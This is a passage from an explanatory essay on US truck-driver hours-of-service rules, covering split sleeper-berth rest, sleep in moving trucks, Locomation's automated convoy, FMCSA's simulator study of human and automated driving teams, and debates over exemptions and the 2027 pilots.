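Six hours in the berth is not enough to start a new shift or to serve as the longer part of a split rest. It can count as the shorter part if the driver spends at least seven hours in the berth later. In that case the driver may legally drive all 460 miles and arrive on time, not counting any delay at the roadside. By then they will have driven for 10.7 hours and have 20 minutes of driving left. After an undisturbed rest, they would have arrived with more than seven hours left.

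A driver who plans to sleep at home after the trip can't use the split, because the longer part must be spent in a berth. Their 14-hour window closes five hours after they wake, with the truck still 160 miles from the destination. If the fault had come an hour later, the driver would have had seven hours in the berth, enough for the longer part, and another three hours off duty would have completed the required rest.

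The law is more lenient here than the sleep research would justify, because it lets a driver whose sleep has just been cut short take the wheel immediately and drive for nearly eight hours. A cautious haulier would have the truck towed or driven to a safe parking place and give the driver the missing four hours of rest. The trip would then take about 20.7 hours plus the recovery time, probably still less than the solo driver's 27.2 hours.

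### Sleep in a moving berth

American team drivers already rest in moving trucks, and regulators let some of them break up that rest more than the standard rules allow. FMCSA (2025) renewed an exemption that lets McKee Foods Transportation's team drivers split their ten hours in the sleeper berth into two periods, without the usual requirement that one last at least seven hours. The exemption doesn't show how well these drivers sleep.

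Noise, vibration, braking and bends can wake a person or make their sleep lighter, and small losses add up. In a hypothetical example, a driver who spends eight hours a night trying to sleep is asleep for 85 per cent of that time (6.8 hours) in a parked truck and 70 per cent (5.6 hours) in a moving one. Over five nights, the driver would sleep six hours less in the moving truck. Poor sleep also makes the planned handover harder, because sleep inertia can last longer in people who are short of sleep.

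Even good data on human teams would not establish how well drivers sleep in automated trucks. A human partner can slow down for rough road, while software may brake more smoothly or more abruptly than a person. Some drivers would lie awake worrying about the software, and others would trust it more than a tired colleague. Researchers could measure the differences by recording the same drivers' sleep in a parked truck, a truck driven by a partner and an automated truck, and testing their reactions after each.

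### Locomation's two-truck convoy

Locomation, an American developer, based its business plan on drivers sleeping in moving trucks. FreightWaves' *Locomation takes next step in deploying autonomous trucking technology nationwide* describes a two-truck convoy in which one person would drive the leading truck while software drove the truck behind. The second driver would rest in the rear truck's berth "off the clock", and the trucks would swap places from time to time. According to Heavy Duty Trucking, the system was meant to keep both trucks moving for 20 to 22 hours a day within the federal rules, which limit each driver to 11 hours of driving. At 60 mph, each truck would cover 1,320 miles in 22 hours, instead of the 660 miles one driver could cover in 11.

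A human driver in the lead truck can solve some problems, such as finding a way through roadworks, but the truck behind has to handle its own sensor failures, or a car cutting into the gap, by itself. Its driver can sleep only if the truck can always stop safely without waking them, because a driver who might be needed is a fallback-ready user and has to stay awake. The convoy also depends heavily on the lead driver, because if they get drowsy, two loaded trucks are at risk instead of one.

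The public trial did not require the extra hours. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that two trucks carried freight for the haulier Wilson Logistics in an eight-day pilot on a 420-mile route between Portland, Oregon, and Nampa, Idaho. That is about seven hours' driving at 60 mph, well within one driver's limit. The company agreed to take 1,120 equipped trucks from 2022, but Darrel Wilson said an off-duty driver in the rear truck would probably come later, if the idea worked.

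Heavy Duty Trucking also reported that an unnamed employee had told a newspaper most of Locomation's roughly 80 staff were about to lose their jobs because the company couldn't raise more money. Locomation called an employee's quote in the story unauthorised and inaccurate. Trouble raising money makes Wilson's order weak evidence that the system worked, though it would not show that the convoy was unsafe.

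### FMCSA's study of human and automated teams

Jeff Loftus, the head of FMCSA's technology division, expected other companies to request exemptions for teams in which a driver and an automated system take turns driving, according to FreightWaves' *FMCSA sees potential for human-autonomous team driver regulations*. The agency commissioned the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute to study such teams. FMCSA's *Safety Impacts of Human-Automated Driving System (ADS) Team Driving Applications* says the data will support the agency's analysis of requests for relief from the hours rules.

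The researchers plan to have about 80 commercial drivers each spend 17 hours at the institute's truck simulator. They will assign each driver to one of four arrangements.

| Arrangement | What participants do | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Driver and automated system share a truck | Drive, then ride or rest while the system drives | 16 |
| Driver leads, automated truck follows | Drive the leading truck | 16 |
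| Driver and automated system share a truck, with a remote assistant | Half drive, half assist the system remotely | 32 |
| Remote driver and automated system share a truck with an empty cab | Drive remotely | 16 |

In the shared trucks, control switches after one or two hours. Participants take a three-minute psychomotor vigilance test just before and after each driving period. Cameras and eye trackers record drowsiness and distraction, and the simulator records steering, braking and lane keeping.

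The simulated truck moves for either 13 or 14 hours of a 16-hour duty period, as parts of the plan disagree. The last two hours are included to show what happens beyond the current limits. In the plan's sample schedule for a shared truck, the person drives for only six hours. In the two-truck arrangement, the driver of the leading truck does all of that truck's driving, so comparing the two groups should help separate the effect of a long day from the effect of long driving.

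This study assumes a Level 4 system that never requires an unplanned takeover, which is the condition drivers need in order to rest. According to FMCSA, when the system encounters a problem it can't solve, it pulls over and parks before the driver returns to the wheel. With a remote assistant, the driver may take over while the truck is moving, before a difficult stretch of road, but only after a minimum time to prepare. The results therefore won't show whether a real truck can avoid unplanned takeovers, and they won't apply to Level 3.

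The short spells of automated driving are a greater limitation. Apart from breaks, nobody gets more than about two hours before the next change of control, so the study can't show whether ten hours in a berth restore a driver. It tests a long working day broken up by periods of riding. A good result might support a longer duty window for people who drive for less than half of it, but it would not justify counting a night in a moving truck as a night's rest. Each person also takes part for only one day, too short for a sleep debt to build up.

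The researchers chose the sample size to detect differences in average reaction time. They calculated that they needed 39 changes of control to detect the difference that Zhang's truck experiment found between drivers watching the road and drivers using a tablet. A sample chosen this way gives little information about rare failures. If none of the 16 drivers in a group crashed, the true share who would crash could still be as high as 17 per cent.

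FMCSA's project page, *Safety Impacts of Human-ADS Shared Driving*, describes a four-year project that also includes track tests, but FMCSA had not published findings there by July 2026. According to FMCSA's November 2025 privacy assessment, *Safety Impacts of Human-Automated Driving Systems Team Driving Applications (ADS-Teams)*, the project will produce a public final report and an anonymised dataset.

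### The arguments for and against longer hours

In 2020, the developer Pronto.ai asked for drivers using its Level 2 driver assistance to be allowed 13 hours of driving within a 15-hour window. FreightWaves' *Pronto AI seeks hours-of-service exemption for Copilot drivers* reports that the company argued that the technology reduced physical and mental stress, and that longer hours would encourage hauliers to buy it and drivers to accept cameras in the cab. The package also included fatigue alerts and a function that tried to stop the truck if the driver didn't respond.

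FMCSA may grant an exemption only if doing so would probably be at least as safe as keeping the normal rule. In *Hours of Service of Drivers* (2020), the agency accepted that the idea of a lighter workload seemed reasonable on the surface, but it denied Pronto's request because nobody had supplied data on fatigue. That was the right decision on the evidence, and the experiments on sleepiness under automation make Pronto's case look even weaker, because a driver with less to do can get sleepy sooner. The extra two hours would not have shortened the 1,000-mile trip, because the driver would still have needed one ten-hour rest. At 60 mph, they would have removed the need for a rest on some trips, such as those between 660 and 780 miles.

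More than 300 people and organisations commented on the request, and 294 opposed it, including safety groups such as Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Opponents cited the lack of safety measures for driver assistance and of a federal framework for automation. One supporter suggested that FMCSA attach extra conditions. Supporters could also reply that nobody can collect data on longer hours if regulators never allow a trial. That is a good argument for a small, closely monitored trial, but Pronto had asked for a renewable five-year exemption for all its customers.

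Hauliers' interests differ. Wilson Logistics stood to gain from Locomation's convoy, while the Truckload Carriers Association opposed Pronto's request. Some opponents feared that an exemption would give hauliers who bought Pronto's product an unfair advantage. FMCSA could avoid this by opening an exemption to every system that meets the same conditions, as it did with the warning beacons.

The Teamsters and other unions also opposed Pronto. TTD (2023), which represents transport unions within the AFL-CIO, later called for binding federal oversight of automated vehicles and warned that they could disrupt millions of jobs. Developers can correctly answer that software doesn't get tired and that a truck with nobody aboard has no driver to tire, but this doesn't help drivers who still have to ride along or those who lose their jobs.

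OOIDA opposed Pronto as well, although it wants more flexible hours. In Land Line's *OOIDA backs hours-of-service provisions, but says drivers must be in charge* (2026), the association argues that it would be safer to let an alert driver leave the berth, drive and rest again later than to make them wait until the rules allow them to drive. It insists that drivers should make this choice and warns that hauliers and their customers may pressure them. However, professional drivers seem to underestimate how sleepy they are. A self-driving truck would also remove much of the choice, because the driver has to take over when the truck reaches its exit, however alert they feel.

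The truck manufacturer Navistar agreed with FMCSA that time at the controls should count as driving. But the company said in FreightWaves' *Driverless trucks debated ahead of proposed regulations* that someone who only does other work, such as inspecting cargo, should not count as a driver just because they are riding in the truck. This makes sense for a person who will never drive the truck, but someone who will drive it later still needs sleep, regardless of their legal status during the ride.

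Developers and insurers agree to some extent that better data are needed. The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, which represents developers, and the American Property Casualty Insurance Association both supported FMCSA's study of human and automated teams. The developers' association specifically mentioned using the study to decide on requests for hours relief.

The leading American developers are working towards trucks without drivers, so there would be no driver's hours to extend. Aurora expects to have 30,000 driverless trucks by 2030, according to Land Line. The *AMERICA DRIVES Act* (2025), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would state explicitly that the hours rules don't apply to an automated truck with no human driver aboard.

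This weakens the case for sleeping on board. On the 1,000-mile trip, one local driver could drive the first three hours, the truck could travel for ten with nobody on board, and another local driver could drive the last 3.7. The load would still take 16.7 hours, and both drivers could sleep at home. In 2019, FMCSA expected some drivers to wait at a designated place for the truck to arrive. If a truck isn't safe enough to travel with nobody on board, nobody should rely on it while they sleep. Sleeping on board would be useful mainly where the truck can safely drive itself but the haulier has no driver at the other end, or where someone has to look after the load.

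### Why the 2027 pilots don't test automation

FMCSA plans two pilots of more flexible hours for 2027, but both concern drivers of ordinary trucks. The sleeper-berth pilot reduces the minimum length of the longer rest period from seven hours to five, which allows splits such as 6/4 and 5/5. The split-duty pilot lets drivers pause the 14-hour window for up to three hours, such as while waiting at a warehouse. According to FleetOwner's *FMCSA advances hours of service pilot programs for truck drivers* (2026), the agency tested each pilot's procedures with nine drivers in the spring and summer of 2026.

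Each full pilot is to have about 256 drivers and last 16 weeks. The Trucker's *Agency will study 14-hour clock pauses, expanded sleeper-berth splits* reports that researchers will compare the same drivers under the current rules and under the exemption, using vigilance tests, sleepiness ratings, driving data and wrist-worn sensors that estimate sleep. This design is better for studying real rest than one day in a simulator because it follows drivers through months of ordinary work.

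The results could affect drivers of automated trucks indirectly. If the five-hour minimum became law, a driver woken after six hours would already have completed the longer part of a split rest and would need only four more hours. But participants in the pilots choose when to divide their rest, so they can plan to wake up, have breakfast and start driving when they feel ready. A driver woken by a fault gets no warning, so even a very good result for 6/4 splits would not show that such a driver is fit to take the wheel.

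The split-duty pilot is even less relevant to automation, since it neither adds driving hours nor tests whether riding in a self-driving truck is restful. To test that, FMCSA would have to include automated trucks in the trial and compare drivers who slept in moving trucks with drivers who slept in parked ones. The sleeper-berth pilot could provide some early evidence if it enrolled enough teams of two human drivers, since their wrist sensors would record sleep in moving berths.
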